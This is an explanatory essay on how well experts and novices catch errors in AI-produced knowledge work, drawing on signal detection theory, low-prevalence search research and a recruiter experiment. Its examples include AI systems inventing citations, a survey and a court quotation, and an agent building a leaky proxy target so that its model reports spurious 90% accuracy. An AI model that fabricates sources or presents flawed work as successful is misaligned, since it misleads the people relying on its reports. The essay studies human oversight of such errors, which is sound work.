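# Who Catches AI Mistakes in Knowledge Work: Novices, Experts and the Limits of Expertise

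## What it takes to notice an AI error

Knowledge work is work that produces judgement, analysis or text, such as consulting, recruiting, law, research and writing. Many people who do it now hand part of it to large language models, AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text and write new text on request. Some of the results are wrong, so people have to decide which to accept. Researchers have run experiments on who notices the mistakes, and in particular on whether experts catch ones that beginners miss.

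*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines overreliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of searching for evidence oneself. A person can also search hard, misjudge the evidence and accept the wrong answer.

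Suppose a consultant asks an AI system to analyze one country's home heat pump market and gets back six clean pages. The draft gives annual growth as 14%, while national statistics show 4%. The forecast omits that a government subsidy drove recent sales and expires next spring. A paragraph on consumer attitudes is based on an industry survey that nobody carried out.

Someone who knows the trade will notice that 14% growth is out of line with recent years. A newcomer can catch the error by checking the statistics, but has no particular reason to check that number before the thirty others. The missing caveat gives readers nothing on the page to look up, so they have to know about the subsidy already or research the market afresh. Catching the invented survey requires no knowledge of heat pumps. Anyone who searches for its title will find within a minute that there are no results, but an experienced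 analyst who finds the paragraph plausible may not bother to search.

In Australia in 2025, a $290,000 government report by Deloitte's Australian firm cited academic papers that do not exist and included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment (Fortune, 2025). Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, raised the alarm. According to Accounting Times, he had found more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to his colleagues. Deloitte corrected the report and wrote that the changes did not affect its findings or recommendations (quoted in a later Fortune article, 2025). That may be true, but a reader could check it only by working through the argument again without the false citations and quotation.

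Wrong figures, omissions and invented sources do not exhaust the possibilities. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, had scientists question an AI system about papers they had written themselves, and sorted the faults into 20 patterns under seven headings:

- incorrect answers
- hallucinations (plausible material that the model made up)
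- incomplete answers
- misread questions
- failures to combine several sources
- faults of format
- technical failures, such as a search step that misses the right passage

Some AI errors contain no false statements. One scientist asked how manufacturers make diffractive optics and got a description of their properties and uses instead: "none of it's wrong. But it's not the question that was asked."

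Martin-Boyle and colleagues then watched ten other scientists read answers about their own papers. All ten spotted some incorrect and some incomplete answers unaided. Only one caught invented citation details, because the system had garbled that scientist's own name. With a checklist that covered citations, the number rose to eight by the paper's tally, though its text lists only five. The scientists used the checklist in the second half of the same session, so a second look may explain part of the gain. The system ran on Mixtral 8x7B, a small and now old model, so its error rate is weak evidence about current models. The model's age less easily explains why specialists overlooked errors in answers about their own work.

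### Why the errors are hard to see

A rough draft used to suggest hurried work, and polished prose at least meant that the author had spent time on the presentation. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that AI breaks this link between the writing and the work behind it, because AI text is fluent and well organised even when the work is thin. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence for this. AI-assisted research manuscripts scored higher on writing complexity than others in all three archives studied, and their complex language often hid weak science.

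Nothing in an AI's text marks which sentences are wrong. An invented survey can have a title, a year and a percentage, just like a real one cited a paragraph earlier.

Checking AI output also takes time. A model can draft a literature review in moments, but to establish whether it is reliable, someone may have to read the sources, examine the assumptions, reproduce a result or consult another expert. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) notes that this takes time even when the draft turns out to be sound. Each later reader who needs to verify the argument has to reconstruct it again. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era* (2026) makes this point about scientific papers, and it also applies to a consulting report passed from team to team.

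At worst, checking an AI's work means redoing much of it. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a large technology company an AI agent and half an hour to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The dataset did not record who had left, and the researchers said so in the brief. Without guidance, the agent invents a stand-in for "left the company" from some of the columns, then uses the same columns to predict it. The model's accuracy is 90% or more because it is only recovering a rule that the agent wrote. Of the 15 notebooks that contained a trained model, 11 had this flaw. To notice it, a reader had to ignore the high accuracy figure and trace how the agent had built the stand-in.

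### How often current models get professional work wrong

How well a model scores depends a good deal on whether partial credit counts. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 615 questions from business-school cases, using lists of expected points that they derived from instructors' solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the three, covered 88.4% of the expected points on average, but it covered every point on only 49.6% of the questions. A missing point need not ruin an answer to an open question, and Patel and colleagues call the stricter score conservative. Still, this is the closest measurement here to the heat-pump draft, since the model's answers included most of what an instructor would want but about half of them left something out.

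*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) used newer models and allowed no partial credit. Professionals in 13 fields wrote 70 requests about complete spreadsheets, and an attempt passed only if it met every criterion on an expert's list. Gemini 4 Argon, the best of 20 model configurations, passed 38.3% of attempts; the median configuration passed 19.3%. These figures probably overstate how often models fail on everyday requests, since each professional started from a workflow in which AI models had already failed them. When asked for the codes that identify housebound patients in a clinical data dictionary, GPT-6 Astra gave only three of the eight, each with the right value, so someone who checked only those three would have found nothing wrong.

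Pass rates don't show how large an error is. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) measured both the size of errors and how much a model varies when it repeats the same task. They used a 2016 competition in which teams of PhD statisticians each wrote a single script to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets. The organisers had simulated the treatments and outcomes, so they knew the true effects. Contestants worked from written instructions and never saw the data. Perrett and colleagues gave the same instructions 20 times, in separate runs, to ChatGPT Codex 5.2, an OpenAI model for programming. They compared its scripts with nine original human entries and nine more that the organisers had assembled afterwards from the best methods.

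The main measure was root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared gap between the estimated and true effects across all 7,700 datasets. Each gap is first divided by the standard deviation of the outcome so that datasets on different scales are comparable. For comparison, statisticians count a treatment effect of 0.8 standard deviations as large.

Three of the 20 scripts did not run. Five ran but failed catastrophically, two of them with errors above 100 billion standard deviations. Eight scored near the middle of the human entries, and the other four did worse than that but did not fail catastrophically. None matched the best human entries. The humans' error scores also varied far less, with a standard deviation of 0.029, compared with about 58 billion for the model's scripts and 709 after Perrett and colleagues removed the two worst. The eight scripts that scored near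 the middle all relied on an existing software package. Most of the poor results came from scripts in which the model wrote a statistical method from scratch and made subtle conceptual mistakes, such as reweighting the sample incorrectly.

Perrett and colleagues argue that if better instructions had helped, the credit would belong to the person, because writing them takes statistical expertise. That is a fair point about what the model can do alone. But they also concede by this argument that a statistician using the model might have got a different result, and the experiment did not include a statistician.

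Someone would probably have noticed the errors in the worst scripts, since a crash is hard to miss and an effect of billions of standard deviations is plainly absurd. The better scripts are more worrying. A 95% uncertainty interval should contain the true effect 95% of the time, but theirs did so less often than that, and less often than the intervals from most human entries. On a single real dataset, nobody knows the true effect, so an interval that is too narrow looks like any other. These results come from one task and one model, which OpenAI has since replaced, so the proportions should not be applied to current systems. Perrett and colleagues leave open how reliably people catch such errors.

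### Four things that go by the name of expertise

Domain expertise is knowledge and practised skill in the subject of the task. It helps a person notice that 14% growth looks odd. Researchers can rarely measure it directly, so they use substitutes. Some researchers use tenure, the number of years in a job, though people can work for years without learning much. Others use baseline skill, a person's score on the same kind of task without AI, which is a closer measure but covers only what the test covers. Still others ask people how expert they are.

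AI experience, meaning familiarity with AI tools and how they fail, is distinct from domain expertise. It makes a reader distrust a citation that fits the argument too well, and an intern may have more of it than the partner who signs the report. *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (2026) treats the two as separate factors that might compensate for, reinforce or diminish each other, and notes that little research has looked at how they combine.

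Many studies blur these distinctions. Ma and colleagues' expertise score averages 28 survey items on years of experience, confidence, and how often a person does data science with and without AI. A high scorer may be an experienced analyst, a heavy user of AI tools or just confident. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) uses perceived expertise throughout, which suits a study of how people feel about advice but cannot show the effect of actual knowledge. Real experts also seldom take part. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers.

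### Three meanings of "expertise protects"

Even with a good measure of expertise, the claim that expertise protects against AI errors can mean three different things. It can be about *level*, meaning that experts are right more often than novices when the AI is wrong. It can be about *loss*, meaning that wrong AI output reduces experts' accuracy less than it reduces novices'. Or it can be about *discernment*, meaning that experts are better than novices at telling wrong output from correct output.

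Some invented numbers show how the first can hold without the second.

| | Correct without AI | Correct with wrong AI output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| Novices | 50% | 35% | 15 points |

Experts are 40 points ahead of novices when the AI output is bad, the same lead they had before AI was involved. The mistake lowered both groups' performance equally, so the table doesn't show that expertise protected people from it. On these numbers, a manager choosing a reviewer should still pick an expert, because that choice depends on how well reviewers perform overall, not how much the mistake affects them.

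Whether experts or novices lose more from the AI's mistakes can depend on whether the loss is measured in absolute or relative terms. The experts' errors rose from 10 in 100 to 25 in 100, and the novices' rose from 50 to 65. Both groups made 15 more errors per 100, but the experts made two and a half times as many as before, while the novices made only 30% more. Novices also have less to lose, because they would have given fewer right answers without the AI.

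The table can't be used to measure discernment because it contains no correct AI output. A reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error without showing any ability to tell good output from bad. To measure discernment, researchers have to include both correct and incorrect output and count reviewers' decisions on each. Signal detection theory then gives separate measures of discernment (d′) and readiness to reject (c). Needless rejection also does harm. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* cites earlier research in which experienced radiologists who dismissed AI advice were more likely to reach a wrong diagnosis.

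### How studies measure detection

Some researchers plant errors in AI output so that they can calculate what share of the errors each person finds. But planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, or of a kind that current models no longer make. People who have agreed to look for mistakes also read more suspiciously than people working to a deadline.

Using output with errors the AI made on its own avoids this problem, but leaves the total number of errors uncertain. Martin-Boyle and colleagues could count only the errors their scientists noticed, with and without a checklist, so they could not count any error missed in both readings.

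Most experiments measure the accuracy of the final answer, as 16 of the 22 in Raees and Papangelis's review do. But a wrong final answer doesn't show whether the AI caused the error. If an analyst already believed, wrongly, that the market was growing at 14% and the AI then agreed, a simple count would record this as overreliance, even though the AI changed nothing. For this reason, most of the experiments have people answer first, then see the AI's advice, then revise if they wish. This isolates the AI's influence, but it also makes people think the problem through beforehand, whereas in an office they usually see the AI's draft first. A correct answer also doesn't show that anyone noticed an error, and people can finish a product without understanding it. Two designers in Ma and colleagues' study delivered notebooks with every required part but could not explain afterwards how their models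 worked.

Asking people how well they checked is even easier, but it shows only whether they believe they checked well, not whether they did. In Ma and colleagues' study, participants who trusted AI more at the outset finished much more confident in their output (a rank correlation of 0.68), but the graders did not find their work any better.

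## Telling good review from mere suspicion

Signal detection theory treats the ability to tell errors from correct work and the readiness to reject work as two separate things. Statisticians and psychologists developed it in the 1950s to study how people decide whether a signal is present when the evidence is unclear. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed applying it to people who oversee AI. The signal is then an error in the AI's output, and each decision to flag or accept that output has one of four outcomes.

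| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| AI output is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| AI output is sound | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The hit rate (H) is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate (F) is the share of sound outputs they flag.

The theory assumes that each claim looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer, who flags any claim above a certain level of suspicion. Wrong claims look more suspicious than correct ones on average, but the two groups overlap. A true growth figure can look odd because a subsidy distorted the market that year, and an invented survey can look ordinary. In the simplest version of the theory, the levels of suspicion in each group follow a bell curve, and both curves have the same width. Discernment (d′) is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The threshold (c) is the distance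 from the midpoint between the peaks to the reviewer's cut-off.

Nobody can observe the impressions themselves, but the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are enough to calculate both quantities:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into the point on a bell curve that has that proportion of the area below it, measured in standard deviations from the centre. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. When c is 0, the reviewer misses wrong claims at the same rate as they flag sound ones. When c is positive, the reviewer leans towards accepting claims.

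The formulas don't work for rates of 0% or 100%, where z is infinite. Researchers usually deal with this by subtracting half a case from a perfect score. Someone who catches 20 out of 20 planted errors then gets a hit rate of 97.5%, while someone who catches three out of three gets 83%. With only three errors, the correction accounts for much of the result.

### Three reviewers and 100 claims

Suppose three people review the same 100 AI claims, of which 20 are wrong. Reviewer A flags 80% of the wrong claims and 10% of the sound ones. Reviewer B flags 80% of the wrong claims and 50% of the sound ones, and Reviewer C flags 30% and 3%. Since z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28, A's d′ is 2.12 and A's c is 0.22.

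| Reviewer | Errors caught, of 20 | Sound claims flagged, of 80 | Claims judged correctly | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 8 | 88 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| B | 16 | 40 | 56 | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| C | 6 | about 2 | about 84 | 1.36 | 1.20 |

A and B catch the same number of errors, so they would look equal in a study that counted only catches. But two-thirds of A's flags point to real errors, compared with less than 30% of B's. B also sends back half of the AI's good work.

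C misses 14 of the 20 errors but is almost as accurate as A overall, because most of the claims are sound. Someone who accepted every claim without reading it would judge 80 correctly, only about four fewer than C.

For a fair comparison, suppose each of the three set a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the sound claims. A would then catch 80% of the errors, C 53% and B 33%. C is therefore better than B at telling wrong from right, even though B caught far more errors at the thresholds they actually used.

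### How much evidence to demand before flagging

No single threshold suits every job. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* gives the example of a commuter who drives if it looks like rain. A commuter who hates getting wet should drive on more of the doubtful mornings, even though some of them will turn out dry.

For a reviewer, flagging a sound claim wastes somebody's time, and accepting a wrong one lets an error through. Counting correct decisions as free, the reviewer should flag a claim when:

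P(wrong, given the impression) × cost of a miss > P(sound, given the impression) × cost of a false alarm

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a claim is wrong after the reviewer has looked at it are the odds beforehand multiplied by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more often wrong claims give that impression than sound ones do. Rearranging the inequality, the reviewer should flag when the likelihood ratio exceeds:

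β = [P(sound) / P(wrong)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

For two bell curves of equal width, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio at a distance x from the midpoint is d′ times x. The best cut-off is therefore:

c = ln β / d′

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) derives the best criterion for people working with automation from the same factors: how common the signal is, how well the observer detects it, and how good or bad each outcome is.

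Suppose a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. If 20% of claims are wrong, β is (80/20) × (1/4) = 1, so the best c is 0. A reviewer with A's discernment who uses that c catches about 86% of the errors. If the AI improves until only 2% of its claims are wrong, β rises to (98/2) × (1/4) = 12.25 and the best c rises to about 1.18. At that c, the same reviewer, just as able and conscientious as before, catches about 45% of the errors.

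The lower hit rate makes sense when misses and false alarms are counted over 1,000 claims. The reviewer misses 29 of 200 errors at the 20% error rate and 11 of 20 at the 2% rate. At the 2% rate, keeping the old threshold would have caught eight more errors but raised about 129 more false alarms. Eight misses are only as bad as 32 false alarms, so the old threshold would have been worse overall. The client gets a report with fewer errors at the 2% rate, though any error in the AI's draft is more likely than not to survive review.

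All of this depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss were 49 times as harmful, the best threshold at a 2% error rate would return to 0. Missing an invented court quotation in a government report could plausibly be that harmful.

The formula also helps diagnose what is wrong with B and C. At the 20% error rate, if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, B's mistakes are as bad as 56 false alarms and C's as bad as 58. If both moved to the best threshold, C's total would fall to about 40 and B's only to 54. A manager could improve C's work a good deal just by asking C to flag more, but B needs more knowledge, more time or better evidence.

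### People miss more when targets are rare

Psychologists have long studied visual search for rare targets, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments found the same effect with driving hazards, mammograms and skin lesions.

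The best evidence from professionals at work comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer, to a hospital's normal workload. They spread them over nine months so that cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases, and none of the 14 radiologists reported noticing an inserted case. Nine months after the last of these readings, six of the radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, so half the cases they saw were cancers.

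The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. They raised fewer false alarms in the clinic, 20% compared with 27%, though that difference was not statistically significant. Seven of the 15 cancers they missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers.

Evans and colleagues interpret this mainly as a change of threshold, the usual finding in this field. Their rates imply that c rose from about −0.28 in the laboratory to 0.16 in the clinic, but also that d′ fell from about 1.79 to 1.37. The radiologists may therefore also have become worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* also found lower discernment when targets were rare, though the change was tiny compared with the change in threshold. The fall in d′ among the radiologists is uncertain because there were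 only 50 cancers and the two settings differed in more than the cancer rate.

One possible reason for a real fall is that people stop looking sooner. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading model in which searchers have two thresholds, one for how much evidence makes something a target and one for how long to search before giving up. A person who gives up early has less evidence to judge by. The equivalent for someone reading an AI's report would be skimming the last ten pages because the first twenty were fine.

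The radiologists' threshold also moved much less than the formula implies. Going from one cancer in two cases to one in 100 multiplies β by 99. With a d′ of about 1.6 and the same consequences for errors, the best threshold would rise by nearly three standard deviations, but theirs rose by less than half of one. The consequences did differ, because a missed cancer could harm a patient in the clinic but not in the laboratory, and this would hold the clinical threshold down. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* adds that people may place thresholds badly because they misjudge how common targets are, how serious mistakes are or how closely targets resemble everything else. The fall from 86% to 45% in the worked example is therefore what an ideal reviewer would do, and a person should not be expected to match it exactly.

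Rarity may matter only if people learn how rare the targets are. In experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, feedback after each decision made people more reluctant to report rare targets. Without feedback, this shift often disappeared, and in some tasks where people sorted items into categories, it reversed. Office work could resemble either case. Reviewers seldom hear about the errors they missed, but each claim they look up and find correct gives them a little feedback that errors are rare. If that is enough to cause the shift, the most diligent checkers will become less suspicious fastest.

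Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), data labellers missed more targets and raised fewer false alarms as targets became rarer. Pooling several people's labels usually reduced both kinds of error. But in one experiment where 10% of items were targets, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and the pooled judgement got worse as more people were added.

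The same would happen to reviewers who each catch 45% of errors. If three of them vote independently and the majority decides, they catch 43%. If one flag is enough to send a claim back, they catch about 84%, and false alarms rise only from about 1% to 4%. The gain would be smaller in practice because real reviewers share blind spots, but a team that requires agreement before questioning a claim is in effect using a high threshold.

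Another idea is to plant known errors in the work so that reviewers expect to find some. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested a version of this in a screening task and found that it was no more sensitive than having two people screen each case.

### Overreliance and underreliance in the same terms

Overreliance means accepting wrong AI output, which is a miss, and underreliance means rejecting correct output, which is a false alarm. "Appropriate reliance" means keeping both low, so results are hard to interpret when researchers report only one. If a warning label halves overreliance, people may have become better at telling good output from bad, or they may have started to reject more of everything. The share of AI output that people accept is also inadequate on its own, because it depends partly on how much of the output was correct.

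In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) separated discernment from willingness to take advice in ten existing datasets. The datasets held over 41,000 yes-or-no judgements by 1,229 people, on questions such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. The AI was right 77% of the time. In the informative cases, where the AI contradicted the person, people switched to its answer only 34% of the time when it was right and kept their own answer 80% of the time when it was wrong.

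The people who rejected 80% of the wrong advice also rejected 66% of the correct advice that contradicted them. With errors as the signal, these hit and false-alarm rates give a d′ of about 0.43, half of Reviewer B's, and a c of about −0.63. (Berger and colleagues treat following correct advice as the hit, so their c has the opposite sign.) Combining people with different thresholds makes d′ look somewhat lower than it is for a typical person, but most of the apparent vigilance here is still people sticking to their first answer.

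These rates also leave out every case where the person and the AI agreed, including those where both were wrong.

Berger and colleagues found that the problem differed between datasets. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy, barely better than chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. They would have improved simply by taking more of its advice. In another, people classified book reviews with 88% accuracy and the AI managed 84%. Their threshold for accepting advice was already close to neutral, so only much better discernment would have brought a large improvement.

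Instead of giving people AI advice, Berger and colleagues suggest collecting a person's answer and the AI's separately, and asking a second person only when the two differ. In a simulation using existing answers, this was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. However, the second person overruled the AI in only 47% of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 80% among people who received advice. Accuracy rose by about 10 points when the AI was right and fell by about 12 when it was wrong, so the overall gain depended on the AI usually being right. Ordinary advice could therefore be better for an organisation mainly worried about missing AI errors. On these figures, it would be better if accepting a wrong answer were four times as bad as rejecting a right one.

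### What to expect of experts

An expert could differ from a novice in discernment (d′), threshold (c) or both. Knowledge of the heat pump market should raise d′, because it makes a false growth figure look odder and a surprising but true one less odd. Expertise could move c in either direction, since an expert may be quick to reject a machine's work or may accept anything that fits what they already believe.

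An expert who is merely more suspicious than a novice will also catch more planted errors, so suspicion is easy to mistake for knowledge. Training can create the same illusion. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier courses that helped people spot AI-generated faces but made them doubt more real photographs.

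If reviewers set their thresholds sensibly, discernment matters more as AI improves. The table shows the share of errors that reviewers with the discernment of A, B and C would catch at their best thresholds, again treating a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm.

| Discernment (d′) | Errors caught when 20% of claims are wrong | Errors caught when 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2.12 (A) | 86% | 45% |
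| 1.36 (C) | 75% | 12% |
| 0.84 (B) | 66% | about 0.5% |

The weakest reviewer catches three quarters as many errors as the strongest when errors are common, but should flag almost nothing when errors are rare, because nearly every flag would be a false alarm. A novice with only a vague sense of what looks wrong therefore adds little to the review of a very good AI system unless they look things up.

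There is little direct evidence on experts. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people word puzzles and had them judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone. Others received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, with or without additional help, and one group got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation.

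Recommendations did not significantly change sensitivity (d′), but they lowered the decision threshold (c) by 0.19 to 0.34, so people needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. People who used the exploration tools without a recommendation had about the same threshold as people working alone. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so measuring only accuracy would not have revealed the lower threshold.

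People who knew more about the task had higher d′, but their knowledge did not predict their threshold, c. This result does not establish Benk and Miller's conclusion that experts are just as susceptible as novices to the shift that recommendations cause. Knowledge could be unrelated to the threshold overall and still change how far a recommendation moves it, and the paper reports no test of that. The participants were also lay people, and a hit meant finding a theme, which is a different skill from noticing an AI mistake.

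Berger and colleagues come closer to testing the second skill. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without AI, they divided participants into thirds by their accuracy without AI. The best third remained the most accurate with AI advice, but there were no systematic differences between high and low performers in discernment or willingness to take advice. In the terms of the previous section, expertise protected in level, but there was no sign that it protected in discernment. High performers are not necessarily experts, though, since two of the five datasets used lay people.

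In the research that Caruso and colleagues review, rare targets affect experts, including radiologists and airport security officers, in much the same way as novices. In one set of experiments on identifying abnormal blood cells, feedback made both experts and novices more reluctant to report rare targets. Without feedback, neither group's threshold for reporting them changed significantly.

### Where the theory fits reviewing badly

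Signal detection theory suits a series of separate items that are each either right or wrong. It fits a consulting report less well, partly because the report's errors differ in kind. A reviewer might have a d′ of 2 for wrong figures and close to 0 for missing caveats, and a single average would hide that difference. Omissions are also hard to count. A reviewer can wrongly demand an unnecessary caveat, but there is no fixed number of unnecessary caveats from which to calculate a false-alarm rate.

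How much the kind of error matters seems to depend on who is checking. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that AI models checking AI-written clinical notes were especially poor at noticing omissions. It cites an earlier study with planted errors, in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though only a quarter to a third of each. It also reports that all five types of fix tested on the AI checkers changed how readily they flagged notes, but none made them usefully better at telling faulty notes from sound ones.

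People may also disagree about what counts as an error. Langer and colleagues include unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, and point out that researchers must choose a standard of fairness before they can count hits and misses. A market forecast raises the same problem if it leaves out a risk that one partner thinks essential and another thinks too obvious to mention.

Errors also differ in severity. A sensible reviewer will question a headline growth figure on slight suspicion but let a doubtful date in a footnote pass. Because the reviewer applies a different threshold to each, pooling the decisions understates how well the reviewer can tell errors from correct claims.

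Most of the experiments are also far from ordinary work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, notes that empirical research on overseeing AI consists mostly of controlled studies with artificial checking tasks and proxy measures. In Berger and colleagues' datasets and Benk and Miller's puzzles, the questions are chosen in advance and each has two possible answers. By contrast, someone reviewing a 30-page draft first has to decide which claims to question.

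Reviewers can also gather more evidence, which the basic theory leaves out. A reviewer who looks up the growth figure in the national statistics no longer has to rely on whether it seems odd. Discernment then depends on how much a reviewer checks as well as on what they know.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) works out when such checking is worthwhile, and tests this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, that checked AI drafts against company financial statements one line at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Checking all nine lines took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile whenever more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error (27 minutes divided by 600). One lookup caught 32% of the errors, three caught 48% and nine caught them all. The reviewer checked more when told that errors were more common, though not in the way the paper's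 model predicted. Because the reviewer was an AI, these results are not direct evidence about people.

The figures suggest that knowing where to look could matter even when AI is very good. If 2% of drafts contain an error, a full check takes more time than it saves. A single lookup with a 32% chance of finding the error takes three minutes and saves 3.8 on average, so it is just worth doing. A lookup on a random line would find the error only 15% of the time and save 1.8 minutes, so a reviewer with no idea where to look would do better not to check.

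## Why people check good AI less: the recruiters' experiment

Checking an AI's work takes effort, and the more reliable the AI is, the less often that effort turns up a mistake. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua reasoned that if people stop checking once an AI seems good enough, they could make more mistakes with a better AI than with a worse one. He built a mathematical model of the problem and then ran an experiment with professional recruiters.

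The model concerns a decision that comes before the choice of a threshold, namely whether to look into a case at all.

### A model of when to check

In the model, a recruiter decides whether to hire a candidate who is either good or bad. An AI gives the candidate a score, s, between 0 and 1. Good candidates tend to get high scores and bad candidates low ones, with these probability densities:

Good candidate: f(s) = a × s^(a − 1)

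Bad candidate: f(s) = a × (1 − s)^(a − 1)

The number a is the AI's precision. When a is 1, every score is equally likely for both kinds of candidate, so the score is useless. As a grows, good candidates' scores cluster near 1 and bad candidates' scores near 0.

The recruiter uses Bayes' rule to turn the score into a probability. If a share p of all candidates are good, then:

P(good, given s) = p × s^(a − 1) / [p × s^(a − 1) + (1 − p) × (1 − s)^(a − 1)]

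The recruiter can now follow the score's suggestion or investigate. Investigating always reveals the truth, but it takes effort worth C, on a scale where a correct decision is worth 1. Investigating is therefore worth 1 − C for certain, while following the score is worth, on average, the probability that its suggestion is correct. So the recruiter investigates only when the probability that the candidate is good lies between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.1, the recruiter investigates a candidate with a 70% chance of being good but not one with a 95% chance.

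When half of the candidates are good and C is 0.1, a more precise AI makes fewer errors but also leaves fewer candidates in the doubtful range.

| Precision (a) | AI alone is right | Candidates the recruiter investigates | Recruiter with AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 80% | 99.0% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 41% | 98.4% |
| 5 | 97% | 10% | 99.3% |

When the AI's precision is 2, the recruiter hires without investigating only if the score is above 0.9. A bad candidate scores that high 1% of the time. When the precision is 3, a score of 0.75 is enough to make the recruiter 90% sure, and 1.6% of bad candidates score above 0.75. The second AI makes half as many errors, but the recruiter investigates only about half as many candidates, and more of the errors get through. When the precision is 5, the AI is so accurate that the lack of checking hardly matters.

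The dip in the middle row depends on the numbers chosen. If C is 0.2, the recruiter is right slightly more often with the second, better AI (96.3% of the time) than with the first (96.0%). Dell'Acqua's theorem is therefore only that more precise AI *can* lead to poorer decisions.

The model's results depend heavily on the assumption that investigating always reveals the truth. Under this assumption, a recruiter with a useless AI makes perfect decisions because they investigate everybody, and distrusting the AI never does any harm. If the AI's precision is 3 but the recruiter believes it is 2, they investigate 73% of candidates instead of 41% and are right 99.9% of the time. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that real effort improves accuracy without perfecting it, and argues that the same tension would remain. But he notes that his assumption rules out an overconfident person who overrides a more accurate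 AI.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the effort the recruiter saves. After subtracting the effort of investigating, the recruiter's average payoff is 0.91 with the first AI and 0.94 with the second, so the better AI leaves them better off even though they make more mistakes. Acemoglu et al. (2026) similarly argue that people who use AI, in general, may try less hard mainly because they can now decide well without the effort. This becomes a problem when the worker does the checking but someone else is harmed by the mistakes. An employer who wants fewer mistakes then has to compensate the worker somehow for checking more than is in the worker's own interest.

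### 181 recruiters and 44 applications

Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters through an online platform and paid them their usual rates, which averaged about $40 an hour, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to call for an interview. They could choose as many candidates as they liked and were told to consider only mathematical ability.

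Normally nobody finds out whether a recruiter was right to reject someone. Dell'Acqua got around this by building the applications from an OECD survey of adult skills, which included each person's numeracy test score. A decision to interview someone was correct if their score was above a set threshold.

He randomly assigned the recruiters to four groups. One worked without AI. Another got recommendations taken straight from the test scores, in effect a perfect AI. The other two used prediction algorithms that software engineers had written for an earlier study. The better algorithm, the most accurate of those from roughly 400 engineers, was right about 85% of the time. The weaker one combined two middling entries and was right about 75% of the time. Neither was a chatbot, which makes the experiment cleaner but less like the work of a consultant reading a six-page draft.

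Recruiters knew from their instructions how accurate their AI was. The first 12 applications were practice, four without AI and eight with it, and recruiters learned after each one whether their decision was correct. They got no feedback on the remaining 32. Dell'Acqua excluded 19 people who failed an attention check, which left 162 recruiters and 5,184 decisions. The table adds his estimated effects to the averages for the group without AI.

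| | No AI | Weaker AI (75%) | Better AI (85%) | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the AI's advice | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on the 10-point scale | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
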